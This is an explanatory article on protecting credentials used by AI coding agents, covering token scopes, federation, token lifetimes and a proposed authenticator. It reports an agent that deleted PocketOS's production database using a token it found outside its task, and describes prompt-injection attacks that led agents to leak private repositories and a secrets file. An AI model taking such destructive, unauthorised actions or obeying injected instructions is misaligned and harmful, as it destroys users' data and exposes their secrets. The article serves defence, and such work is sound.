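A broker keeps the keys from an attacker who takes over the agent, but it also stores them in one place, so an attacker who takes over the broker may get all of them. Kenney and colleagues cite the AI platform Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets stored for Spaces, the applications it hosts. Hugging Face advised affected users to replace their credentials. They all had to treat their secrets as exposed, even though the intruder may not have taken or used every one.

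On a developer's laptop, the broker's security depends on the host. Docker stores secrets in the system keychain if there is one. On Linux servers without one, it saves them in a file protected only by file permissions. A malicious package that runs on the host under the developer's account could read that file, just as the Nx script read other files.

Local MCP servers that the developer registers with Docker Sandboxes also run on the host, outside the microVM. Docker tells developers to treat them as trusted programs. A compromised server would be on the host with the keys, and could look for them there if it ran under the developer's account.

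By default, a stored key for a service such as GitHub is available to every sandbox the developer runs. When she sets up the broker, she can limit some of the damage by assigning the key to one sandbox, so that an agent working on another project can't use it through the broker.

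## An agent with an over-broad token: the case for scopes

A broker can hide a token from an agent, but the agent can still do whatever the token and the broker's rules permit. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The agent used a valid token that PocketOS had created for a much smaller job, and no attacker was involved.

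### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a company that hosts applications. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote the fullest account of the data loss, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while the data was still missing. He had given the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files.

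The agent needed an API token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had made the token for adding and removing custom domains, but it also permitted every other operation in Railway's API. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume that held the production database. It took nine seconds, and the API did not require confirmation.

Crane believed that the backups had gone too, because Railway stored them with the volume. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. A week later, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating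 Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still described the three-month-old copy as the final outcome, though it also quoted Railway as saying that it had restored the customer's data.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two companies agree that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token covered the whole account, and that nobody had asked for a deletion. Only Crane describes the task, the file and the token's original purpose. The agent's reason for the deletion is even less certain. When Crane asked it to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but that may not be the real reason.

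### Would a narrower token have saved the database?

Crane wrote that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's token page didn't make clear which one to choose.

Railway's *Public API* lists three types of token that users can create in the dashboard. An account token can do anything its owner can do, a workspace token works in one workspace, and a project token works in one environment of one project. Crane was therefore wrong that tokens can't be limited to an environment, but apparently right that they can't be limited to particular operations, since Railway lists no way to create a token that can only manage domains.

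A project token for staging could not have touched the production database. But PocketOS presumably needed the token for the domains its customers use, which belong to production. The narrowest token for that job, a project token for the production environment, would have protected the company's other projects but could probably still have deleted the database's volume.

Railway's own fix was to delay deletions through its API by 48 hours so that users could undo them, as its dashboard already did. The fix did not involve scopes. The delay protects customers from deletions even if their tokens are too broad, but it does not stop a thief from copying the data.

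PocketOS also never gave the agent this token. The agent found it in a file it could open. While the token was still there, neither giving the agent a more limited token nor filtering its environment would have helped. To limit an agent, a developer has to narrow, move or revoke every token it can reach.

### GitHub's four options

GitHub has much finer permissions than Railway, although its oldest type of token is also very broad.

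A classic personal access token acts on behalf of the user who creates it, with scopes the user selects from a list. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the `repo` scope gives full access to public and private repositories, including permission to change code and manage collaborators. The `public_repo` scope covers only public repositories. Neither can be limited to a single repository, and no classic scope allows reading private code without also allowing changes to it. Some dangerous actions need a further scope. For example, deleting a repository requires `delete_repo`, and editing workflow files requires `workflow` in most cases.

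GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained personal access tokens as a replacement for classic tokens. The user chooses one owner (herself or an organisation), the repositories the token can access, and a level of access for each kind of data. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists 29 permissions for repositories alone. An organisation can require approval before a fine-grained token can access its private resources. Its owners can also view and revoke individual fine-grained tokens, but they can't see members' classic tokens and can only block them.

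An app installation token belongs to a GitHub App, a registered program with its own identity. An organisation installs the app on some of its repositories and grants it permissions. The app can then request a token limited to some of those repositories and permissions. The token expires after an hour. If the app does not specify permissions, the token gets all of the app's, so a careless programmer can lose most of the benefit.

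GitHub Actions creates a `GITHUB_TOKEN` for each job, which can access only the repository that contains the workflow. The maintainer can set the token's permissions for the whole workflow or for one job with the `permissions` key in the workflow file. GitHub's *Automatic token authentication* explains that when the key is used, the token gets no access beyond the permissions listed, except to basic information about the repository. Without the key, the token gets the repository's default permissions, which may include permission to change code. The Nx attacker got in through a token with that permission.

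GitHub's *Assigning permissions to jobs* points out that a job's permissions apply to every action and command in the job that uses the token. If one step runs an agent and a later step publishes a release, the maintainer should put them in separate jobs.

### The same agent leaks each token

Suppose a developer runs an agent that labels new issues in one private repository, and she can also change code in her employer's other 30 repositories. The agent leaks its token to a stranger. Whichever type of token she used, she had chosen the narrowest settings that let it do the job.

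| Token | Setting | What the thief can do | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | `repo` | Copy and change the code in all 31 repositories, and use any rights she has to manage collaborators and webhooks | When she revokes it, at an expiry date if she set one, or after a year without use |
| Fine-grained | Write access to issues in one repository | Read and edit that repository's issues, and comment in her name | When she revokes it, or at an expiry date if she set one |
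| App installation | Write access to issues in one repository | The same, in the app's name | After an hour at most |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | `issues: write` | The same, in the name of GitHub's automation account | When the job ends |

The classic token is by far the worst to lose. The thief could copy the company's code or publish it, as happened to victims of the Nx leak. The thief could also change a test script and wait for an existing workflow to run it, possibly with secrets in its environment.

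None of the other tokens gives the thief access to private code, but private issues can be sensitive too, for example if they describe unfixed security flaws. The thief could also write comments containing a prompt injection. With the fine-grained token, those comments would seem to come from the developer, so they could get past a filter that lets agents read only what the project's members write.

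None of these tokens can be limited to labels. The Japanese guide *GitHubのPersonal Access Token(PAT)のパーミッションが細かすぎる* shows that a single permission covers issues, comments, assignees, labels and milestones. To prevent the agent from commenting, the maintainer needs a separate write job, as in GitHub's staged writes.

Narrow scopes also help when nobody steals the token but the agent follows a stranger's instructions. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent using GitHub's MCP server to read private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach. If it had covered only the public repository, the agent could not have used it to read the private ones.

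### Which service should accept the token

Besides a scope, a token can have an audience, the service that should accept it. An authorization server can write the audience into a token, and every other service should then refuse that token, even if it is genuine and has not expired. A client has to send its bearer token to the service it uses, so without an audience check, a malicious MCP server could take an agent's token and use it at another service that trusts the same authorization server.

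An attacker exploited a missing check of this kind at Railway in October 2026. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker partly escaped from an isolated build and read a credential belonging to Railway's build servers. Railway had intended the credential only for completing builds, such as uploading the results, but Temporal, the system that scheduled build tasks, accepted it as coming from a trusted client. The attacker used it to read records of other builds, including some of the secrets passed to them.

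The credential could also fetch saved copies of source code, and the attacker used it to obtain Railway's internal code, which helped them find more weaknesses. Before Railway regained control the next day, the attacker had decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. An audience check in Temporal would have blocked one important step, but fetching the source code was a problem of scope, because the credential permitted it.

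The build records also contained GitHub app tokens, each of which could read only one repository. Someone who stole one could have copied that repository, but could not have changed it or opened any other.

Ganesan's proposed authenticator goes further than a label in the token. It creates a separate key for each service, and the program that runs the agent determines the destination from the network connection, so the language model can't choose a different destination for the signature. If an attacker tricks the agent into contacting a fake site, the agent has no credential that would work there, and the attacker can't pass the agent's signature on to the real service.

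### Tokens that the holder can narrow

An agent may need to give a helper program less access than the agent has. With most tokens, it has to request a narrower one from the service. A macaroon, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, lets the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone.

Macaroons use a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

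1. The service has a secret key, K. It creates a token with an identifier and the code s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), and gives both to the agent.
2. The agent adds a restriction, such as "only the documentation repository", and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction).
3. The agent gives the helper the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀.
4. The helper sends these with its request. The service starts from K, recomputes both codes and compares the last one with s₁. It then checks that the request obeys the restriction.

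The helper can add another restriction in the same way, using s₁ as the key. It can't remove the first restriction, because that would require s₀, which it can't recover from s₁. Each program can therefore reduce the token's access before passing it on, but can't expand it.

This only works if the helper can't get the agent's original token. If the agent received the macaroon in an environment variable and the helper runs as the same user, the helper can usually read the unrestricted version in `/proc`. A macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals one can use it within its restrictions.

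A restriction such as "only add labels" also has no effect unless the service's programmers have written a check for it. Neither GitHub nor Railway lists macaroons among its token types. A GitHub App can do something similar by requesting a narrower installation token, but each one requires a new request to GitHub.

Ganesan's design applies the same principle to agents that delegate work to other agents. The second agent's permissions must not cover any service or action that the first agent's don't, or last any longer. The second agent also gets its own key, so it never needs the first agent's credential.

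### Why developers still choose broad tokens

Scoping is easiest for a job that never changes, such as labelling issues. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug doesn't know in advance which permissions the agent will need. It might have to read a shared library in another repository, look at the logs of a failed build or change a workflow file. Granting all of these permissions at the start makes the token broad again, but without them the agent may stop halfway through while the user is away.

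Some services don't offer the permission she wants. In *API token read only access*, Railway customer mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token and learned that tokens inherit their owner's access. Another customer later asked for read-only tokens specifically for AI agents. But GitLab's *Fine-grained permissions for Git and other operations* describes tokens limited to chosen resources and permissions, and DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* lists separate scopes for each type of resource and action. A host with scopes like DigitalOcean's could give a company like PocketOS a token that can manage domains but not delete storage.

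DigitalOcean also offers a simpler "Full Access" option, which includes new functions as the company adds them. A token with this option may therefore permit more next year than it does today, even if its owner changes nothing.

Narrow tokens also fail in confusing ways. The first test in Railway's documentation fetches the user's name and email address, and it works only with an account token. kkeril, in *API token doesn't work*, ran this test with a new token and got the message "Not Authorized" with the code for an internal server error. Other users suggested switching to an account-wide token. jjao, in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, had a similar problem with a workspace token and solved it by making the same switch. Both customers probably needed the broader token for what they were trying to do, but people who run into this a few times will reasonably start with the account token.

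GitHub's fine-grained tokens have gaps too. Users can't use them to contribute to public repositories where they aren't members, which rules out much open-source work, and a single token can't cover several organisations. GitHub said at their 2022 launch that it planned to fix both problems, but its documentation still lists them. Suominen (2026), in *GitHub Tokens for GitHub CLI*, describes the appeal of classic tokens as "zero compatibility surprises". He lists `repo`, `read:org` and `gist` as the minimum scopes for full use of GitHub's command-line tool. With these scopes, an agent can read every private repository its owner can, and can also publish text in a public gist.

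### Making narrow tokens practical

These are good reasons not to expect one perfectly scoped token, but a developer can get much of the benefit without predicting every step.

The simplest measure is to separate read access from write access. The agent investigates with a token that can only read the relevant repositories and build logs, and gets a write token only when it has a change to propose. Most of the uncertainty is in the investigation, where a mistake can't delete anything. Read access is still risky, since the agent can leak private code if it has a way to send it out.

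Separate accounts can help where tokens are too coarse. A Railway customer could invite a second user with a restricted role and create the agent's token from that account. An open-source contributor could give her agent a GitHub account that has no access to private repositories. Even a classic token from that account can't reach her employer's code, because a token never gives more access than its owner has. But she then has another account to manage, and she has to keep her main account's tokens off the agent's machine.

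Creating a new token for each task also avoids guessing what future tasks will need. A small program outside the agent's reach can hold a GitHub App's private key and request a token for the one repository the developer has named. If the agent needs a second repository, the developer approves a new token for that task, and the next task starts with access to one repository again. Permissions added to a permanent token usually stay. The short life of each token also limits how long a leaked copy works, but the program now holds a key that can create many tokens, so it needs at least as much protection as the token did.

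This can become tiresome if the agent asks every few minutes, and a developer who approves every request without reading it gains little. It works better to set up the usual permissions for a kind of task in advance. GitHub lets a project publish a link that opens the token form with permissions filled in, and provides one for updating code and opening a pull request. If the link doesn't set an expiry date, the form suggests 30 days or less. The developer still has to select the repositories, but she doesn't have to go through the whole list of permissions.

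Railway's OAuth option also makes it easier to narrow access. The user chooses which projects to share and whether the program gets viewer, member or admin access, and Railway issues access tokens that expire after an hour. Its hosted MCP server uses browser login and short-lived tokens, so the developer doesn't have to keep a token on disk. An agent can still misuse any tool that makes changes, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection when he says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The server also wouldn't have protected PocketOS while the old account token was still in a file, because the agent could have ignored the server and called the API directly.

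## Replacing a stored key with short-lived tokens

A GitHub Actions workflow that runs Claude Code usually gets a static Anthropic API key from a secret in the repository's settings. With workload identity federation, the maintainer stores no key. Each job sends Anthropic proof of which repository it belongs to and receives a token that expires within minutes.

GitHub Agentic Workflows has supported this for Claude since June 2026. According to GitHub, Gemini workflows can do the same through Google Cloud, and Codex workflows through Microsoft Azure. Copilot workflows don't need a stored key either, because they can use the token that GitHub creates for each job.

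Replacing a stored key with a short-lived token shortens the credential's life but does not narrow its access. By default, Anthropic's short-lived token gives the same access as an API key for the same workspace (a division of a company's account).

### One exchange

The maintainer first has to tell Anthropic which jobs to trust. In Anthropic's web console, she registers GitHub as an issuer of identity tokens, creates a service account for the workflow to act as, and writes a federation rule that connects the two. The rule lists what a job's identity token must contain, such as the name of the repository.

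She then adds these records' IDs, which are not secret, to the workflow file. She also gives the job the `id-token: write` permission. Despite its name, this permission lets the job request identity tokens but does not let it change code, according to OpenAI's *GitHub Actions*.

Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* describes what happens when the job runs:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token with `https://api.anthropic.com` as its audience.
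2. GitHub returns a signed token. It contains the repository, the branch, the workflow, the event that started the job and the account that triggered it.
3. The job sends this identity token to Anthropic, along with the ID of the federation rule.
4. Anthropic verifies the signature with GitHub's public keys. It also checks that the token has not expired and that the issuer, the audience and the repository match the rule.
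5. Anthropic returns an access token, which the job attaches to its requests to Claude.
6. The job repeats the exchange before the access token expires.

In an ordinary workflow, one step of the job fetches the identity token, and Anthropic's software library exchanges it for an access token. In Agentic Workflows, the API proxy outside the agent's container makes this exchange, so the agent doesn't receive the access token.

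A rule that is too broad can accept the wrong jobs. Anthropic's example rule accepts only runs from the main branch of one repository. If the maintainer loosens it to cover every event in the repository, it also accepts runs started by pull requests, so Anthropic advises keeping a separate check on the branch.

Even the strict rule allows a workflow that starts when someone opens an issue, because that workflow runs from the default branch, usually `main`, and passes the branch check. This matters for agents because Anthropic can tell which job is requesting a token, but not whose instructions the agent in that job is following.

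OpenAI offers a similar exchange for its own API. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives an example in which OpenAI issues a short-lived token only if the issuer, repository and branch all match. The maintainer can also restrict the token to some of the service account's permissions. OpenAI offers federation for Codex too, but only as a beta that it must enable for each customer.

### How long the tokens last

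GitHub's identity tokens expire after about five minutes. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* and OpenRouter's *Workload identity federation* explain how each provider ties the lifetime of its own tokens to that expiry, which they do in different ways. (OpenRouter gives customers access to many companies' models.) The last column follows from the other two.

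| Provider | Longest lifetime allowed | Limit set by the identity token | Longest lifetime in a GitHub Actions job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 hours | Twice the identity token's remaining life | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI | 1 hour | The identity token's remaining life | About 5 minutes |
| OpenRouter | 15 minutes | The identity token's remaining life | About 5 minutes |

Anthropic's default token lifetime is one hour, and its setup wizard suggests 10 minutes. The choice makes no difference for a GitHub job, because the limit in the third column applies first. Even if a maintainer sets the rule to 24 hours, the token lasts about 10 minutes.

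The identity token is also a bearer token. For about five minutes, anyone who steals it can exchange it from another computer, because the IDs that go with it are not secret. If the token carries a unique serial number, Anthropic accepts it only once, so a stolen token is useless after the job has exchanged it. If a thief exchanges it first, the job's own exchange fails, and the failure appears in Anthropic's authentication history.

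### The leftover API key

Anthropic's software library checks for credentials in a fixed order and uses the first it finds. It checks the variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` before the federation settings. Anthropic warns that a leftover key "silently shadows federation": if the maintainer sets up federation but forgets to remove the variable, the workflow keeps using the static key. She has no reason to suspect this, because the workflow runs normally.

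Emptying `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` does not help. According to Anthropic's *WIF reference*, the library treats an empty value as a key and tries to log in with it. This can easily happen in GitHub Actions if a maintainer deletes the secret but leaves the line that loads it, because GitHub substitutes empty text for a missing secret. The workflow then fails, which is annoying but much safer than quietly continuing to use the old key.

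Codex has the opposite order of precedence. According to OpenAI, it uses federation instead of API keys and stored logins if either of its two federation variables is present. Codex then ignores a forgotten key, but the key stays in the environment, where another program can still steal it.

Anthropic recommends making the change in this order:

1. Set up federation while the old key is still in place.
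2. Run `ant auth status`, a command that shows which credential the library has chosen. At this point it should still be the API key.
3. Remove the key from the workflow's secrets, container settings and shell profiles, then run the command again to confirm that federation has taken over.
4. Delete the key in Anthropic's console.

Only the last step protects against copies of the key that someone has already made. It also reveals any program that still depends on the key, because that program will stop working.

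### Usable time after a theft

A stolen credential works until it expires or until its owner notices the theft and revokes it, whichever comes first:

usable time = the smaller of (remaining lifetime) and (time to detect and revoke)

A static key does not expire, so a thief who copies one can use it until the maintainer notices and revokes it, which might take 30 days. If the thief instead copies a 60-minute token 10 minutes after the provider issued it, the thief can use it for only 50 minutes, about 1/860 of the time, even if the maintainer still takes 30 days to notice.

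A short token lifetime helps only when theft is detected slowly. A maintainer who notices every theft within five minutes and can revoke the credential at once limits the thief to five minutes with either a stored key or a short-lived token, but few teams are that fast.

Several cases suggest that owners often leave leaked keys in place for weeks or longer. About half of the secrets GitGuardian found in the first Nx leak still worked when it checked. Three weeks after that leak, attackers started the first Shai-Hulud worm using tokens that victims had not replaced. Apiiro found that half of the repositories with secrets in Claude Code's settings file had exposed the file for at least 217 days, although it did not test whether those secrets still worked.

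There is less evidence on how soon thieves use stolen credentials. The Nx attacker published the malicious packages about two days after the pull request that apparently led to the theft of the npm token. The AMOS infostealer that Field Effect detected uploaded its victim's credentials in under two minutes, and an automated attacker could try them immediately.

### A theft that took 28 seconds

Limiting a credential's lifetime to minutes may seem pointless if software can steal and use it in seconds. An October 2026 test by the security company Adversa AI supports this objection. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Adversa got GitHub's Copilot CLI to leak a developer's secrets by asking it to read a single web page.

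Copilot was running in autopilot mode, so it didn't stop to ask for approval. The page contained scrambled instructions that safety filters could not read, and the means to unscramble them. Copilot unscrambled the instructions and carried them out. The contents of a `.env.prod` file, where many projects keep the passwords and keys for their live systems, reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later. Nothing on the screen showed the transfer.

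The attack's success depended on the model. One model carried it out in half of the attempts, and two others refused. When Copilot chooses the model automatically, the user does not see which one is running. GitHub declined to treat the result as a vulnerability, on the grounds that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

No practical token lifetime would have prevented this theft. Anthropic's shortest token lifetime is 60 seconds, so a fresh token would still have worked when it reached the attacker. Shortening lifetimes further would not help much, because the attacker could have the agent make the harmful request directly instead of sending the token out.

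The file left the machine in 28 seconds, but the passwords and keys in such a file are often static, so they can stay useful long afterward. An attacker who collected them in October could try them in December, sell them, or keep them until the company had something worth stealing. A token that expires after 10 minutes can't be used in any of these ways.

Forgotten copies of a short-lived token also become harmless once it expires. The tj-actions attackers wrote secrets to public build logs, where anyone could find them long after the job had ended. GitGuardian found about eight copies of each working secret on machines that a Shai-Hulud worm had infected. If those secrets had been short-lived tokens, the copies would have expired before most people could find them.

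Short-lived tokens are also much harder to resell. Symantec pointed out that thieves can sell stolen AI keys, but a buyer has little use for a token that expires before the sale is complete. A thief would instead have to sell continuing access to the infected machine, which would last only until the victim cleaned the machine or the job ended.

A short-lived token gives little protection if its holder can use it to obtain a long-lived one. In the Nx case, the attacker's first credential was a GitHub token that lasted only as long as one job. That was long enough to start the publishing workflow and obtain the npm token, which was static and still worked two days later.

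The model providers block the most direct way of doing this. OpenAI does not accept federated tokens for its administrative functions, and Anthropic's default scope excludes those functions. But the default scope does let a token's holder upload files and skills (packages of instructions for Claude) and start agent sessions on Anthropic's servers. A thief could upload a malicious skill in a few minutes, and it might remain after the token expired. The maintainer should therefore check for changes made with a stolen token even if the token is no longer valid.

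### New tokens from inside the job

Malicious code that is still running in the job may not need to steal the access token. If the job has the `id-token: write` permission, the environment variables `ACTIONS_ID_TOKEN_REQUEST_URL` and `ACTIONS_ID_TOKEN_REQUEST_TOKEN` together let it request identity tokens from GitHub. Anthropic notes that both variables work for the whole job.

This brings back the problem that federation was supposed to solve, because a credential that can obtain new tokens has replaced the API key in the environment. A malicious package that the job loads inherits the two variables unless something filters them out, and even then it can usually read them from another process's `environ` file. It can then repeat the exchange at any time.

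The formula needs an adjustment in this case. Suppose a job runs for 20 minutes and the malicious code starts at minute 5. The code can request its last access token just before the job ends, and that token works for up to 10 more minutes, so the attacker has access for about 25 minutes instead of 10. If the package is one of the project's regular dependencies, the attacker regains access each time the workflow runs, until someone removes the package.

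Code in the job also sets the audience of each identity token it requests. If a company's cloud provider and package registry trust the same repository, malicious code in a job that was only meant to call Claude could request identity tokens for those services too. In the TanStack attack, the malicious code used this kind of exchange to get publishing credentials from npm. For a repository that several services trust, `id-token: write` can be more dangerous to expose than a model key, which at worst gives access to one provider.

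The best protection is to perform the exchange where the agent's child processes can't reach it. GitHub says that on the Codex route in Agentic Workflows, both the access token and the credentials for requesting identity tokens stay outside the agent's sandbox. The workflow also won't start unless the proxy reports the right configuration. A malicious package in the agent's container could still send requests to the model through the proxy, but could not request a token for the company's cloud account.

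A maintainer who doesn't use such a proxy can reduce the risk with stricter rules at the other services. GitHub lets her define a deployment environment, a named stage such as "production", and require a person to approve each job that uses it. If the package registry accepts only identity tokens that name that environment, the agent's job can't publish anything, because its tokens don't name it. She has to write such a rule for every service that trusts the repository, because an attacker needs only one service with a loose rule.

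### Scheduled rotation

Many companies keep static keys and replace them on a schedule, for example every 90 days. Rotation limits a key's remaining lifetime in the formula. On a 90-day schedule, a key stolen at a random moment has 45 days left on average, provided the team revokes the old key when it creates the new one. To match a 10-minute token, the team would have to replace the key 144 times a day.

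Rotating a key is still better than never changing it, and it gives the team practice at replacing a key, which they will need after a leak. Rotation is also the only option for the many services that do not support federation, including most databases that use ordinary passwords.

Rotation also causes outages. If the team forgets to update a program, that program fails on the day they cancel the old key, possibly months after anyone last looked at it. After an outage like this, teams may leave the old key active for a while to be safe. If nobody goes back to cancel it, the company has two working keys.

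Automating the job avoids some of these mistakes, but the program that replaces the keys then needs a more powerful credential of its own.

Federation also involves rotating keys, though the maintainer mostly doesn't see it happen. GitHub periodically changes the private key it uses to sign identity tokens, and Anthropic and OpenAI download the matching public keys automatically. If a company runs its own identity service, Anthropic advises publishing each new public key at least 15 minutes before signing tokens with the matching private key, because otherwise exchanges may fail for up to a minute. A company that uploads its public keys by hand must also update them each time the signing key changes, or every exchange will fail.

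Short-lived tokens can also expire in the middle of a job. Anthropic's library tries to get a new token two minutes before the old one expires and reports an error if it still has no new token 30 seconds before expiry. In a GitHub job, each renewal requires a fresh identity token, so a workflow that saves one at the start and never replaces it will work in a short test but fail once a task takes longer than about 10 minutes. Anthropic rejects the second exchange, and the job receives only "Authentication failed", so the maintainer has to look up the reason in the console.

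These faults usually appear soon after setup, while the person who made the change still remembers it, whereas a missed copy of a rotated key can cause a failure much later. So if a model provider supports federation, there is little reason to keep and rotate a static key in GitHub Actions.

### Tokens that need a private key

Federation works less well on a developer's laptop, where no service like GitHub can confirm each job's identity. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes the browser login that the company offers for interactive use. The login replaces the static key, but the software saves an access token and a refresh token in a file in the developer's home directory, where a malicious package running under her account can read them.

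Sender-constrained tokens would make copying such a file less useful. The internet standard RFC 9449, published in 2023, defines one kind, called DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession":

1. The client creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests an access token, it proves that it has the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key.
2. For each request to the API, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement. The statement includes the address, the type of request, the time and a fingerprint of the access token.
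3. The API checks that the signature comes from the key tied to the token and that the statement matches the request.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign the statement, so the API refuses the request. Copying an old statement doesn't help much, because it is valid only briefly and for only one address and type of request. In the exposure formula, a stolen token's usable time is zero if the thief doesn't have the private key.

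The client therefore has to store the private key separately from the token. Secure hardware can prevent the key from being copied, but malicious code on the same machine may still be able to use the hardware to sign its own requests for as long as the code is running.

The exchanges that Anthropic and OpenAI document return ordinary bearer tokens. OpenAI comes closest to tying a token to its workload, with an option for workloads that identify themselves with a certificate, a signed file that has its own private key. The workload must present a certificate both to request a token and to call the API, but OpenAI says it checks the two separately and does not tie the token to the certificate. Someone who stole a token would still need a certificate that the company's settings accept, but apparently not the one used to get the token. OpenAI's exchange also doesn't check lists of revoked certificates,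 so the owner of a stolen certificate can't rely on revoking it in the usual way.

### The Agent Authenticator

The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, combines sender-constrained tokens with the secure hardware and human approval described earlier. It adapts passkeys, which let people log in to websites with a private key that stays on their device. An agent working alone can't use a passkey, because the person has to confirm each login, for example with a fingerprint.

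Ganesan's design moves that confirmation to when a developer connects her agent to a service. The authenticator shows her a plain-language list of what the agent may do there and for how long, and she signs this list, called a mandate, with her own passkey. The agent can then log in without her, as long as it stays within the mandate.

At each login, the authenticator signs a statement that contains the service's address, the requested action and a counter that always goes up. If the counter has not increased, the service treats the key as copied and cancels the credential. Otherwise it issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key through DPoP. When the developer approves a high-risk action on her phone, her passkey signs that one action, so an attacker can't reuse the approval for anything else.

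A service can also find out how well the agent's keys are protected. The authenticator reports one of four levels, from keys held only in software to keys in protected cloud hardware that also isolates the agent's code. A company could require a certain level before it lets an agent publish.

Ganesan has not yet built the full system or measured how it performs. He evaluated the design by judging how five real incidents would have turned out with it:

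| Incident | Expected outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious issue that led an agent to copy private repositories | Contained | The mandate names the repositories the agent may use |
| Comment and Control | Blocked | The agent's environment contains no secrets |
| Several attacks on coding agents through branch names and settings files | Contained | The authenticator enforces the rules outside the agent |
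| Nx | Blocked | The disk contains no credentials to steal |
| Shai-Hulud | Blocked | A person must approve each release, and stolen credentials do not work on other machines |

The word "blocked" is optimistic for Nx because it requires every service the victims used to have adopted the design and the victims to have removed all their older credentials. A developer who installs the authenticator but leaves an npm token in a configuration file would still lose that token, just as a leftover API key undermines federation. For services that have not adopted the design, Ganesan would let the authenticator fetch ordinary tokens and keep them away from the model, but they would still be bearer tokens.

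The result for Shai-Hulud depends on people reading what they approve. A maintainer who publishes often may get used to approving releases, and an attacker who has added malicious code to the project can wait for the next genuine release. Her phone would show an accurate description of the action, but not that the code was malicious. Ganesan accepts that frequent requests may make people careless and says this needs user studies.

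He also plans to use formal verification software to look for flaws in the protocol that an informal analysis could miss. Privacy is another open problem, because services could compare the hardware's reports and recognise the same machine. The design also requires identity providers and services to accept its signatures, which a developer can't arrange herself. By contrast, a maintainer whose workflow calls Claude can set up federation and delete the old key today.
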